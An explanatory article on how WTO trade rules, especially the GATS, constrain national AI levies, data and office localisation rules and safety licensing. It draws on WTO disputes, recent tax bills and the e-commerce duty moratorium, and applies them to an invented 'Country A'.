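# How international trade law constrains national AI safety levies and local requirements

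## AI levies, local requirements and safety conditions, and the trade rules they meet

International trade law is the body of treaties in which governments promise one another how they will treat foreign goods, services and companies. The main treaty on services took effect in January 1995, but it also applies to the laws that governments are now drafting for AI. When a model running in Virginia answers a hospital in Nairobi, trade law treats this as a service exported from the United States to Kenya. A government that taxes the service, requires its supplier to open a local office or blocks it until it passes a test may be breaking a promise to the exporting country, even if the law never mentions foreigners.

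Three kinds of national AI measure can conflict with trade rules. An AI levy is any compulsory charge on supplying or using AI services, whether legislators call it a tax, a regulatory fee or a contribution to a fund. A local requirement obliges the supplier to keep data, servers, a legal entity or staff in the country where it sells. A safety condition is a licensing, testing, disclosure or design rule that an AI system must meet before or while a supplier offers it.

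### The levies, and what the money is for

Levies have attracted the most proposals. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists options for US federal, state and local governments, from electricity taxes on data centres to a tax on AI companies' revenue. He argues that besides raising money, a tax can make data centres bear the costs they impose on their neighbours or discourage layoffs. A levy's purpose also matters to trade lawyers, because a government may have to cite it to defend the levy.

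Arthur Mensch, who runs the French model developer Mistral, called in the Financial Times in March 2026 for a levy to pay creators (*AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*). All commercial providers of AI models in Europe would pay a share of their revenue to reflect their use of content that is publicly available online. The money would go to a central European fund for new content and the cultural sector. In return, Mensch says in a quote in Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe*, providers would be shielded from liability for training on material accessible online. Press reports differ on the rate. Tech.eu repeats a figure of 1 to 5%, which Mistral did not confirm. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's external affairs chief, told the news agency AFP that the company was suggesting 1.0 to 1.5% of revenues, which is the figure to use because it comes from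 the company.

Mensch stresses that foreign providers would pay on the same terms as European ones, including Mistral. The spending would be less even, because the fund would support European culture while most of the large payers are American. In recommendations from the same month, the European Parliament rejected the idea of a flat-rate payment for a general licence to train and asked instead for licensing deals that include individual creators, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*.

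Token taxes are meant to address a different worry, that AI will shrink the wages governments rely on for tax revenue. A token is the unit of text, often a short word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes. The US government expects to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026, compared with $404 billion in corporate taxes, according to Congressional Budget Office figures cited in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced an AI tax bill in Congress when that article came out in May, but there were at least three by the end of September.

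The most detailed of them is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in the US House in August. Large AI companies would pay a tax either on the value of their tokens or on their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, whichever tax is higher. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, gives the starting rates as 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue while unemployment is 5% or less, with both rising as unemployment rises. At those rates, a company would pay the token tax only if its tokens were worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, as might happen if it gave much of its output away. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the company that deploys the model would pay if it uses the model to cut workforce costs, as Representative Casar's *Casar Leads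 Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains. The proceeds would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care. Unless it passes first, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Senator Mark Kelly's September bill has a similar purpose and a wider base. It would tax digital advertising revenue, AI usage and the "excess profits" of AI firms, and put the money into a fund for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Its advertising tax resembles the digital services taxes that several countries already charge on large online groups' gross revenue. Those taxes are the nearest precedent for an AI levy, and they have drawn threats of US retaliation. Outside the United States, McElroy (2026), in *Tax on AI tokens could fill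 UK fiscal slump*, reports on a British think tank's case for tax reform, and The Point's *'Imagine siding with the tech bros'* covers Australian senator David Pocock's call for a 5% levy on AI data centres. A data centre levy would presumably fall on companies that build in Australia, so a supplier serving Australian users from Singapore would escape it.

Critics of token taxes doubt that anyone can define the tax base. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, told Bloomberg Government that it is hard to define a single token when software can divide and rearrange data without limit. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation would rather extend value-added tax to digital services that it does not yet cover. Although Bray did not argue this, his approach would also have an advantage under trade law, because a broad consumption tax usually falls on local and foreign sellers alike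 and does not need to single out AI companies or large ones.

A levy that only funds oversight has a more modest purpose, and the cost of that oversight limits how much it should raise. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* calls for an independent US agency to license AI development, and suggests that fees from the companies it regulates could fund it, as drug makers' fees help fund the Food and Drug Administration. New York has already legislated for a similar charge in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which requires large frontier developers to pay pro rata shares of the state's cost of administering the law. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had, with its affiliates, over $500 million of gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The governor signed the final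 version on 27 March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

In a GPT-4-era entry for an AI governance hackathon, Sammet and Wale proposed a deliberately heavy tax on AI training to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, roughly human-level abilities. The tax would grow with the number of parameters in the model and the number of bytes of training data, above a threshold that spares small projects. Anyone who trained an existing model further would have to count the data already used on it, which would stop developers from avoiding the tax by splitting a large run into small ones. Their worked example sets the constants so that a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text owes $1 billion, about 200 times their estimate of the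 training cost. A narrow skin-cancer detector would owe very little at the same rate.

Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, one that makes whoever causes a harm pay for it. A commenter on the paper replied that carbon taxes work because many emitters each do harm roughly in proportion to what they emit, and that extinction risk does not follow this pattern. A country where nobody trains large models could collect such a tax only when a foreign developer offered the finished model there, so the tax would be a charge on an imported service.

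These purposes justify different amounts. A levy for oversight can cover whatever the regulator spends. A risk tax should match the harm, so it raises less as it reduces that harm. A tax that replaces lost payroll revenue has no obvious limit below the full shortfall. If a government announces one purpose but sets the rate for another, it gives challengers an easy argument, and trade law may not accept its real purpose as a defence. The services treaty's list of accepted purposes includes protecting human life but not supporting the arts.

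### Rules on where suppliers sit and what they must prove

Local requirements for AI range from mild to severe. The European Union's AI Act has a mild one, which requires most providers of general-purpose models from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it. A more severe requirement is that the servers be on a country's territory, which a government may impose even though it removes much of the advantage of selling over a network. The RAISE Act shows that a regulator can manage without requiring a local office. It makes large developers list the address of each office they have in New York and give the state named contacts, but they don't need to have an office there.

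Safety conditions vary just as widely. The RAISE Act relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they deploy a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. ControlAI's proposal would go further and require separate licences to train any model above 10^25 operations, to run a very large computing cluster, and to build applications on a licensed model.

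A single clause often belongs to more than one category. No large developer may deploy a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs, so the levy is also a condition of entry. Exemptions can matter as much as rules. The Act exempts academic research at accredited universities "in New York State" but not at foreign universities. Anyone challenging that difference would first have to show that any trade in services was involved.

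### How the WTO works

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the agreements that apply to measures like these. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) adds rules on product standards and testing. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, including most AI that companies sell over a network. Ramzanali's list includes a tariff on AI chips, which would fall under the GATT because chips are goods, while a tax on the answers those chips help produce would fall under the GATS.

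Only governments can bring a WTO case, so an AI company that objects to a foreign law has to persuade its own government to bring one. The two governments consult first, and if that fails, a panel, normally of three people, hears the dispute. A losing government could once count on the standing Appellate Body to hear an appeal, but that body lost its quorum in December 2019. A panel that finds a violation recommends that the losing government bring its law into line with WTO rules. It cannot strike down the law or award damages for past losses. If the losing government does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, for example by raising tariffs on the loser's exports.

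The GATS reaches further down than many officials expect. It applies to measures by central, regional and local governments alike, as the WTO's *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2013) warns, and the United States would therefore have to answer for New York's law. The treaty sorts services trade by where the supplier and the customer are:

| Mode | What happens | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
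| 1. Cross-border supply | The service crosses the border; neither party moves | A bank in one country queries a model on servers in another |
| 2. Consumption abroad | The customer travels | A patient abroad pays for an AI diagnosis at a clinic there |
| 3. Commercial presence | The supplier opens a local branch or subsidiary | A foreign developer's subsidiary sells to local hospitals |
| 4. Presence of natural persons | The supplier's people travel | An engineer flies in to install a system |

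Mode 1 (cross-border supply) and mode 3 (supply through a commercial presence in the country) matter most in AI disputes. A rule that every supplier must have a local subsidiary still allows mode 3 but almost entirely rules out mode 1.

Each member's schedule of commitments lists the services it opens to foreign suppliers and the terms on which it does so. Most members based their schedules on a common classification of 12 broad sectors and about 160 sub-sectors. For each service it lists, a member states its limits on market access and national treatment for each mode of supply. "None" means that the member keeps no limits, and "unbound" means that it has made no commitment. A member could also write exceptions into its schedule, and the WTO gives discriminatory taxes and residency requirements as examples. A country that reserved such a right in the 1990s can use it on AI suppliers today.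 A country that wants to withdraw a commitment now must negotiate compensation with the affected trading partners.

Three duties matter most.

*Most-favoured-nation treatment* (GATS Article II) requires a member to treat like services and suppliers from all other members equally well. If it waives a safety test for models from one member, it must also waive the test for comparable models from all the others. This duty applies even to services outside the member's schedule, apart from exemptions that members listed when they joined.

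*National treatment* (Article XVII) requires a member to treat foreign services and suppliers no worse than like domestic ones, but only in sectors listed in its schedule of commitments. The duty is to give both equal opportunities to compete, so a rule with identical wording for both can still breach it by weighing more heavily on foreigners in practice. Lawyers call this de facto discrimination.

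*Market access* (Article XVI) also applies only in scheduled sectors, and forbids six kinds of limit. Four cap the number of suppliers, the value of transactions or assets, the number of operations or quantity of output, and the number of people a supplier employs. The other two restrict the type of legal entity and foreign shareholding. A law that allowed only five companies to sell AI models would break this rule even if it chose the five without regard to nationality.

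A government that breaches one of these duties can still defend its measure under an exception. The GATS lets members take measures necessary to protect public morals, public order or human life and health, among other aims, and it has a separate exception for essential security interests. The complaining government first has to show a breach, and the defending government then has to prove that an exception applies. A safety law with an excellent purpose can therefore still be found in breach, and its government may then have to show that no reasonably available alternative would have restricted trade less.

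The work of testing a measure follows from that structure:

1. Find the commitments that cover the service, in each mode of supply.
2. Classify the charge as a tax, a regulatory fee or a customs duty.
3. Test the levy, the local requirement and the safety condition separately for breach.
4. Try the exceptions on whatever fails.
5. Estimate the response, in WTO litigation and in retaliation outside it.
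6. Redraft, and run the test again.

Even if the schedule is blank at step 1, the analysis continues because most-favoured-nation treatment still applies. Many governments have also signed regional trade agreements with stricter rules on data and source code, so a lawyer has to repeat the first steps for each agreement.

### An illustration: the law of Country A

Country A is an invented WTO member, and all its figures are invented. Its parliament is considering a three-part AI law.

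Part (a) is a levy of 2% on local AI revenue. It applies to any corporate group with more than $1 billion of worldwide revenue and more than $20 million of AI revenue in Country A. A group that passes both thresholds pays on all of its local AI revenue, and a group that misses either one pays nothing. The bill makes no mention of nationality. Its effects in this illustration are as follows:

| | Foreign suppliers | Domestic suppliers | Total |
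|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue earned in A | $5.0bn | $500m | $5.5bn |
| Revenue subject to the levy | $4.8bn | $100m | $4.9bn |
| Share of revenue subject to the levy | 96% | 20% | 89% |
| Levy at 2% | $96m | $2m | $98m |
| Levy as a share of all AI revenue in A | 1.92% | 0.40% | 1.78% |

Foreign suppliers earn about 91% of the AI revenue in Country A and pay about 98% of the levy. The government says the levy is to fund a new safety regulator, which costs $30 million a year, but it raises $68 million more than that.

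Part (b) is a local requirement. Any AI that public bodies, banks or hospitals use must run on servers in Country A, and its provider must have a subsidiary there. Other customers may still buy AI from abroad.

Part (c), the safety condition, bars anyone from offering a model trained with more than 10^26 operations until a laboratory accredited in Country A has passed it. New York uses the same threshold, but Country A's obligation is much heavier because developers must wait for a laboratory's approval rather than publish their own assessments.

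Two imaginary companies illustrate the combined effect of these measures. The first is a foreign developer with worldwide revenue of $40 billion. It earns $150 million in Country A by selling hospitals access to a model that is above the training threshold and runs on servers abroad. It owes a levy of $3 million a year, must move the service onto local servers and set up a subsidiary, and cannot sell until the laboratory passes its model. The second is a domestic company that also earns $150 million from hospitals. Its worldwide revenue is $400 million, its servers are already in the capital and its model is below the threshold. It owes no levy and does not have to move its servers or submit its model for testing.

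## Finding out which trade commitments cover AI services

Lawyers have to classify an AI product before they can judge whether a country's law breaches its trade commitments. The foreign developer that sells Country A's hospitals access to its model may have a strong trade claim or almost none, depending on what it is selling. If it sells data processing, and Country A has opened data processing to foreigners, the developer's government can invoke that commitment. If it sells medical services, which many countries never opened, its government has much less to invoke. If the same model were imported inside a surgical robot, a different treaty would apply.

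### Good, service or both

The GATS defines the supply of a service but not the word "service", as a WTO panel observed in *China – Electronic Payment Services* (2012), a dispute over card payments. So lawyers have to look at how each AI product reaches the customer.

A chatbot subscription is a service because the model stays on the supplier's computers, the subscriber gets answers and no object changes hands. Access through a programming interface, which lets another company's software send requests to the model, is a service for the same reason, although the buyer usually builds the answers into its own product.

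The mode of supply is less obvious. The World Economic Forum's *ChatWTO* (2024) raises the possibility that a user who logs on to a foreign website has in effect travelled to the supplier. The service would then be consumption abroad (mode 2) rather than cross-border supply (mode 1), and members made different commitments for the two. Mode 1 has stronger support. Antigua relied on it when challenging US laws against internet gambling, which also involved people at home using foreign websites, and the panel accepted that mode 1 includes supply over the internet.

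Downloaded weights are harder to classify as a good or a service. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The buyer keeps a copy, as with a book, but a file sent over a network doesn't pass through customs. *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), lists the line between goods and services as one of the gaps AI exposes in current rules. Earlier digital products raised the same problem, and WTO members have discussed electronic commerce since 1998 without settling it. For now, a careful lawyer would test a rule on weights under both the goods and services treaties, and check who the exporter is. If a company in Country A downloads free foreign weights and sells answers from its own servers, the service is domestic, and the foreign developer has little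 trade of its own to defend.

A robot or a car with AI inside is a good, but its maker may also sell a service, such as a monthly subscription to driving software that runs partly on remote servers. One law can fall under both the goods treaty and the services treaty, as the Appellate Body held in a 1997 dispute over bananas. It later applied China's commitments on importing goods to Chinese rules on cinema films, although the reel is not the main thing a cinema exploits. Roessler's *Appellate Body Ruling in China–Publications and Audiovisual Products* discusses other commentators' worry that, under that ruling, a paper lottery ticket could turn a lottery into trade in goods. An AI equivalent would be to treat a model as a good because a bank's staff log in to it with a plastic security key, which would be odd.

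National treatment applies to all goods, but it applies to services only in the sectors a government has listed in its schedule. A government with an empty services schedule would therefore prefer AI to be classified as a service, while an exporter facing that government would prefer it to be classified as a good. The TBT Agreement covers only goods. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, an essay in the Yale Journal of International Law, points out that the WTO's detailed subsidy rules also cover only goods. Those rules would apply to aid for making AI chips but probably not to aid for writing the software that runs on them.

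*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* (2026), an article in the Journal of World Trade, calls the classification of generative AI a strategic choice because it determines which treaty applies and therefore which national rules are allowed. The article rejects a general "goods" label as legally and strategically untenable, and analyses national AI laws as measures on services. The products above support the legal objection, because a label for all generative AI would have to cover chatbots and programming interfaces, which give customs no object to inspect or value. Strategically, a government that called all AI a good would give up whatever freedom its services schedule leaves it. A robot can still be classified as a good, since the objection is to the blanket label.

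### The 1991 list

Soprana (2022), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, finds that once AI counts as a service, the GATS applies to any AI policy that affects trade in it, but how strictly it limits that policy depends partly on how the service is classified. Most members based their schedules of commitments on a list called W/120, which the GATT secretariat drew up in July 1991 and matched to the United Nations' provisional product codes from the same year. Members did not have to use the list, but where they copied a code into their schedules, the UN's description of that code helps to show what they promised.

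The list has aged badly. Peng (2024), in *Data-Driven Platform as Service*, notes that it has an entry for fax services and none for search engines. Commentators have tried to fit Google under at least six headings, including data processing, database services and advertising. When the United States moved against TikTok and WeChat in 2020, China claimed that US commitments in five different areas covered the two apps. AI invites the same kind of argument:

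| Heading | UN code | Why AI might belong there | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 843 | The supplier's computers turn a customer's input into output | The 1991 codes describe tabulation and rented computer time |
| Database services | 844 | Customers get information over a network | A language model generates text; it does not simply retrieve records |
| Software implementation | 842 | Suppliers adapt and install AI for clients | Renting access to a finished model involves little of this work |
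| Medical and dental services | 9312 | The customer receives a diagnosis | Commitments often assume a qualified professional |
| Legal services | 861 | The customer receives legal advice | The same |

The first three belong to the group called computer and related services. At least 77 countries have made commitments on data processing, so whether that heading covers AI affects many countries' obligations.

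The Appellate Body ruled in the gambling case that a service can fall under only one heading. If it could fall under two, and a member had opened one sector fully and the other not at all, nobody could tell what the member had promised. Under the UN codes' rules for choosing between headings, the more specific description takes priority. If that does not settle the matter, a composite service is classified by the component that gives it its essential character. These rules seem to place an AI that diagnoses skin cancer under medical services, since "medical" describes it more specifically than "data processing". However, WTO panels have not applied the rules mechanically.

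### Old words and new technology

The US schedule at issue in the gambling case listed "Other Recreational Services (except sporting)", with "None" beside mode 1 in the market access column. The US government said it had always regulated remote gambling strictly and had never meant to open its market to online casinos, but it lost the argument over whether the entry covered gambling. The panel relied on technological neutrality, the principle that the GATS does not distinguish between technical means of supplying a service. A full mode 1 commitment therefore covers supply by post, telephone or internet. Peng notes that the Appellate Body never reviewed this finding because the US appeal concentrated on other points.

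A closely related question arose in *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products*. China had joined the WTO in 2001 with an entry for "sound recording distribution services". It later barred companies with foreign investment from distributing music electronically, and the United States complained. China replied that the entry covered only discs and tapes, because when China negotiated it, the country had no established online music business and no legal framework for one.

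The WTO's Appellate Body rejected that defence in December 2009. Dictionary definitions of "distribution" covered intangible things as well as physical ones, so the judges turned to the rest of the schedule. China's separate commitments on distribution already covered almost all physical goods, so it would not have needed a special entry under audiovisual services if it had meant only discs. The neighbouring entry on videos also covered intangible content.

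The Appellate Body's reasoning reached beyond music, as it found the terms in China's entry "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time". It reasoned that members had taken on continuing obligations for an indefinite period, and that if words kept their meaning from the day of signing, two countries with identical entries could have different duties because they joined in different years. China also invoked progressive liberalisation, the idea that members open their markets gradually through rounds of negotiation. The Appellate Body accepted the idea but found that it gave no reason to narrow promises a member had already made. China could not rely on its own intention alone either, because a schedule expresses the common intention of all the members.

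Applying this ruling to AI would extend it further. The panel found that electronic distribution of music was already technically possible and in commercial use before China's schedule took effect. The Appellate Body did not base its interpretation on that finding, but it did not have to decide whether a commitment covers a technology that nobody could have bought when the member signed.

### One service or several

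The payments case is the better guide to choosing among headings because most AI products combine several activities. The United States brought it on behalf of card networks, which authorise card payments and then clear and settle them between banks. China's schedule covered "all payment and money transmission services, including credit, charge and debit cards". China argued that card networks do not pay anyone, and that clearing and settlement belonged under a more specific heading that China had never listed.

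The WTO panel started with the entry that China had listed, rather than with the more specific heading, because the US claim rested on that entry. Deciding which heading was more specific would also have required studying both in detail. The panel then reasoned that a supplier of payment services enables a payment between two other people rather than paying anyone itself, and that the word "all" in the entry covered every service essential to that. Authorisation, clearing and settlement belonged together because a card payment is incomplete until the money has moved. Under the panel's test, a combination of services can go under one heading if it produces a distinct service that suppliers sell and customers consume as such. China showed that separate companies handled authorisation and settlement in France, but the panel did not think the number of suppliers mattered.

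China also cited WTO guidelines from 2001, under which a commitment on one service gives no right to supply uncommitted services that are inputs to it. The panel found no evidence that the networks' services were inputs to the banks' services, and remarked that the reverse was at least arguable.

The United States won on classification but not on all its claims. Hoekman and Meagher, in an article named after the case, explain that the panel found no breach of China's market access commitments, because China had set no explicit limits on foreign entry, but did find a breach of national treatment.

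If a patient photographs a mole and an app tells her whether it is cancerous, she is buying a diagnosis. The app processes data, but she doesn't buy the processing separately, so a commitment on data processing would probably not cover the app. A hospital that sends scans to a general model and leaves the diagnosis to its own doctors is buying something much closer to data processing.

The difference depends on how much the supplier controls the final service. Peng describes a similar distinction in EU law. The EU's Court of Justice classed Uber as a transport service because it had decisive influence over the rides, but Airbnb as an information service because hosts and guests could manage without it. Those judgments do not bind the WTO, but they suggest what evidence a panel might want about an AI supplier, such as who signs the diagnosis and whether the customer could get one without the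 model.

### Did members agree to open AI?

There is a fairly strong case that the old computer-services commitments cover general-purpose models. "Data processing" is at least as generic as "sound recording", and members who wanted to exclude a technology could have said so in their schedules. In the music case, the United States argued that if each new technology needed a new negotiation, members could escape their commitments whenever the technology changed. The same reasoning applies to AI.

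The World Economic Forum gives the opposing argument that members could show they never envisaged generative AI when they opened computer services, which then meant business software. This is surely true of the negotiators, but it is a weak legal argument because China said much the same about online music and lost.

Peng's better objection concerns the wording of commitments rather than the negotiators' intentions. It is hard to tell a new way of supplying an old service from a new service. Her example of an old service supplied in a new way is Taiwan's commitment on "Cellular Mobile Phone Services". Its negotiators were thinking of second-generation networks in 2002, and the same words now cover the fifth generation. The service is still phone calls, just as a downloaded song is still a song. It is less clear that a model that drafts contracts, writes programs and plans holidays is still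 "processing data". If it is, the heading covers almost every online service. Peng warns that technological neutrality, taken to an extreme, would automatically extend trade commitments to every new generation of technology, even though governments made them before they knew the security risks.

A panel would probably still put access to a general-purpose model under computer services. The customer sends data, and the supplier's computers process it and return the result, which fits the ordinary meaning of the words. The main alternative is the residual sector at the end of the 1991 list, which covers services not included elsewhere. A finished medical or legal service would more likely fall under its own sector. Neither case involved AI, so neither gives governments certainty.

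### Reading a schedule entry

Schedules have four columns: the sector, limits on market access, limits on national treatment, and additional commitments. The table shows China's entry for sound recordings as an example, following the Appellate Body's description. The table leaves out mode 4, the movement of staff, because it matters little for music sold online.

| Mode | Limits on market access | Limits on national treatment |
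|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-border supply | None | None |
| 2. Consumption abroad | None | None |
| 3. Commercial presence | Foreign suppliers must form contractual joint ventures with Chinese partners; China keeps its right to examine content | None |

The first column to read is the sector column, which lists "sound recording distribution services" without limiting them to physical media. That omission decided the case. The next step is to find the mode of supply, which here was a foreign company setting up in China. China's entry in the market access column required such a company to have a Chinese partner. "None" in the national treatment column meant that China had to treat the joint venture no worse than a domestic distributor, and China violated this commitment by banning such ventures from electronic distribution. The last column is for additional commitments, and China used it, under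 the wider audiovisual heading, to admit 20 foreign films a year to its cinemas on a revenue-sharing basis.

An entry for computer services works in the same way. Before relying on it, a lawyer should also read the horizontal section at the front of the schedule, which sets out limits that apply to every listed sector. That section may contain a reservation about taxes or subsidies that the computer services entry doesn't repeat.

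### Classifying Country A's three measures

Country A's schedule, like the rest of the illustration, is invented. It has no horizontal reservation on taxes or data.

| Sector | Mode 1 | Mode 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and related services | None | None |
| Medical and dental services | Unbound | None |
| Legal services | Not listed | Not listed |
| Technical testing services | Not listed | Not listed |

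The entries are the same for market access and national treatment, so "None" marks a full commitment.

The levy in part (a) applies to revenue from AI services, so it falls under the GATS. If the bill's definition of AI revenue also took in sales of robots, the GATT would apply to that part. Foreign suppliers have $4.8 billion of revenue subject to the levy, all of it in this example from services supplied across the border, and it divides as follows:

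| What they sell | Likely sector | Revenue | Levy at 2% | Commitment in mode 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and access to models | Computer services | $4.0bn | $80m | Full |
| Finished diagnoses | Medical services | $600m | $12m | None made |
| Finished legal advice | Legal services | $200m | $4m | None made |

A challenger can therefore invoke national treatment against about 83% of what foreign suppliers pay. If Country A, which has made no commitments in the residual sector, persuaded a panel that AI belonged there, that share would fall to zero.

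The local requirement in part (b) mainly concerns computer services in mode 1, which Country A has opened without limits. The developer with $150 million of hospital revenue sells access to a model and leaves diagnosis to the doctors, so it can probably rely on this commitment. If it sold finished diagnoses from abroad, it would fall under an entry marked "unbound", which means Country A has made no commitment. Sales to banks raise a similar question because the GATS has a separate heading for financial data processing, but that heading covers suppliers of other financial services, not a general AI developer. GATS Article XIII exempts rules on services that a government buys for its own use from the duties on most-favoured-nation treatment, market access and national treatment. Country A therefore has much more freedom to impose requirements on AI services bought by its ministries than on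 those bought by private hospitals.

Part (c), the safety condition, applies to anyone who offers a model above the training threshold, however the model reaches the customer. For a chatbot or a programming interface, the relevant commitment is again the one on computer services. For a robot that contains such a model, the GATT and the TBT Agreement apply. For downloaded weights, Country A should prepare for claims under both the goods and the services rules. The clause also affects testing services, which its drafters may not have considered. It gives the testing work to laboratories accredited in Country A, and foreign laboratories might want that work. Because Country A has not listed testing services, it owes those laboratories neither market access nor national treatment.

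Country A owes foreign suppliers most-favoured-nation treatment even for services not listed in its schedule. If it accepted test results from laboratories in one country, other members could demand the same opportunity for their own comparable laboratories. The same duty protects foreign suppliers of legal advice and medical diagnoses, so Country A could not exempt one country's suppliers from the levy and charge comparable suppliers from another, unless it had listed an exemption from the duty when it joined the WTO.

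## Deciding whether the charge is a tax, a fee or a customs duty

Country A's bill would impose a 2% levy on AI revenue, but "levy" has no fixed meaning in trade law. The charge could be a customs duty, an internal tax or a regulatory fee, and each has its own rules. Many governments have promised not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions, but they can still tax them. Governments also have a special defence for direct taxes, but it does not cover fees.

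WTO judges classify a charge by how it works, whatever domestic law calls it. The leading case is *China – Auto Parts* (2008). China's usual tariff on imported car parts was about 10%, but it charged 25%, its tariff for whole cars, when a manufacturer used so many imported parts in a car that China treated the car as imported. China defended the charge as a customs duty, but the Appellate Body looked at what event made the manufacturer liable. An importer owes a customs duty because a product enters the country, whereas an internal charge depends on something that happens afterwards, such as a sale. Liability for China's charge depended on what manufacturers did with the parts inside China, so the charge was internal, and China lost because it did not impose the same charge on domestic parts.

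| Type of charge | What makes a supplier liable | Main rules for services |
|---|---|---|
| Customs duty | Something enters the country | Agreements among some governments not to charge duties on electronic transmissions |
| Internal tax | A sale, revenue or profit in the country | Most-favoured-nation treatment; national treatment in scheduled sectors; a special defence for direct taxes |
| Regulatory fee | The supplier needs a permit or comes under supervision | The same two duties; for many members, authorisation fees must also be reasonable |

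### Customs duties after Yaoundé

In May 1998 WTO ministers declared that they would continue not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions. They had to renew this moratorium about every two years. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, points out that ministers never defined an electronic transmission, and that nobody could bring a case over a breach because the declaration was not part of any enforceable WTO agreement. Indonesia held that the moratorium protected the signal but not its content. In 2018 it created a tariff heading for downloaded software and other digital goods, but kept the rate at zero.

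The moratorium lapsed at the end of March 2026, after a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that the other 164 members supported. As Jose explains, the two countries wanted a two-year extension like earlier ones, while the United States wanted a longer one to give businesses more certainty. Neither Brazil nor Turkey was asking to start charging duties.

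An older argument about development lay behind the argument over dates. Some developing countries want to keep the option of imposing duties, to raise revenue and protect young digital industries. Their opponents reply that duties would raise little and that a consumption tax would raise money more efficiently. Short renewals suit a doubtful government because each one gives it something to bargain with.

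According to The Nation Thailand, Turkey said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but talks that month failed to end the deadlock with Brazil. The WTO's General Council, where all members meet between ministerial conferences, discussed the matter again in October but made no decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

Smaller groups have made their own promises. In April, 23 members including the United States, Britain, Japan and Mexico agreed not to charge one another e-commerce duties, according to Reuters' *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties* (2026). Their statement, quoted in Kanth's *WTO* (2026), called this a "temporary, plurilateral measure". A second statement took effect on 8 May for an unspecified period. It began with 19 members, and Jose counts 23. It covers content as well as the signal.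 She warns that governments joining it may be giving up flexibility, because it lacks the exceptions that trade agreements usually contain.

The E-Commerce Agreement has more participants and would be enforceable. The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) lists 40 participants, including China, Japan and the European Union but not the United States, India or Brazil. They represent 66 WTO members counting the EU's 27 states, or 67 with the EU itself, which is also a member. The participants failed to get the consensus needed to add the agreement to the WTO's rules, so in Yaoundé they adopted arrangements for applying it among themselves.

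The E-Commerce agreement will enter into force 30 days after the 45th acceptance. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, so the EU and 18 others would be enough. Participants are aiming for mid-2027 (Omnitrans, *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force*, 2026). Switzerland is consulting on the agreement until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, *WTO*, 2026).

Article 11 of the agreement bans customs duties on transmissions between people or companies of different parties, expressly including their content. It also confirms that parties may impose internal taxes, fees and other charges if these comply with WTO rules. Other trade agreements also combine a ban on duties with freedom to tax, as in Global Affairs Canada's *Article 3-1 Customs Duties on Products Delivered by Electronic Means*. A government that breaks the Article 11 ban could face a panel, with arbitrators hearing any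 appeal in place of the defunct Appellate Body. The usual general and security exceptions apply to the agreement, and a developing country can postpone any provision for up to five years, then for up to two more.

The agreement's standing at the WTO is in dispute. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that India and Pakistan questioned the use of WTO institutions for a deal that members had not adopted. In October the United States argued that the WTO's director-general had no authority to act as the agreement's depositary, the official who receives countries' acceptances, and the EU disagreed, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). The dispute is about who may run the agreement, and it would not release a government from a ban it had accepted.

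American AI companies will get no direct protection from an agreement their government has not joined. They do have some protection from other agreements. USTR told the General Council that the United States already has agreements barring such duties with most of its major trading partners.

### Would a levy on imported AI be a duty?

Suppose instead that Country A exempted domestic suppliers and charged its 2% only on AI supplied from abroad. It would lose only $2 million of its $98 million in revenue. Suppose also that it had accepted the E-Commerce Agreement and the agreement was in force.

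A challenger would argue that the charge is a customs duty because it applies only to imports. In the China car parts case, the test was which event created the liability, and a judge could tell because a car part crosses the border first and goes into a car later. When a bank in Country A queries a model abroad, the import and the sale happen at the same time, so the test is harder to apply.

Even so, the charge looks more like an internal tax. Liability depends on a year's revenue from local customers and on two revenue thresholds, and no official has to record anything entering the country. The fact that only foreigners pay does not by itself make the charge a customs duty, since China's charge also applied only to imports and the Appellate Body still found it internal. A charge on each token arriving from a foreign server would be much closer to a duty, because the supplier would owe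 it on entry. Anyone designing a token tax should therefore choose the event that triggers it carefully.

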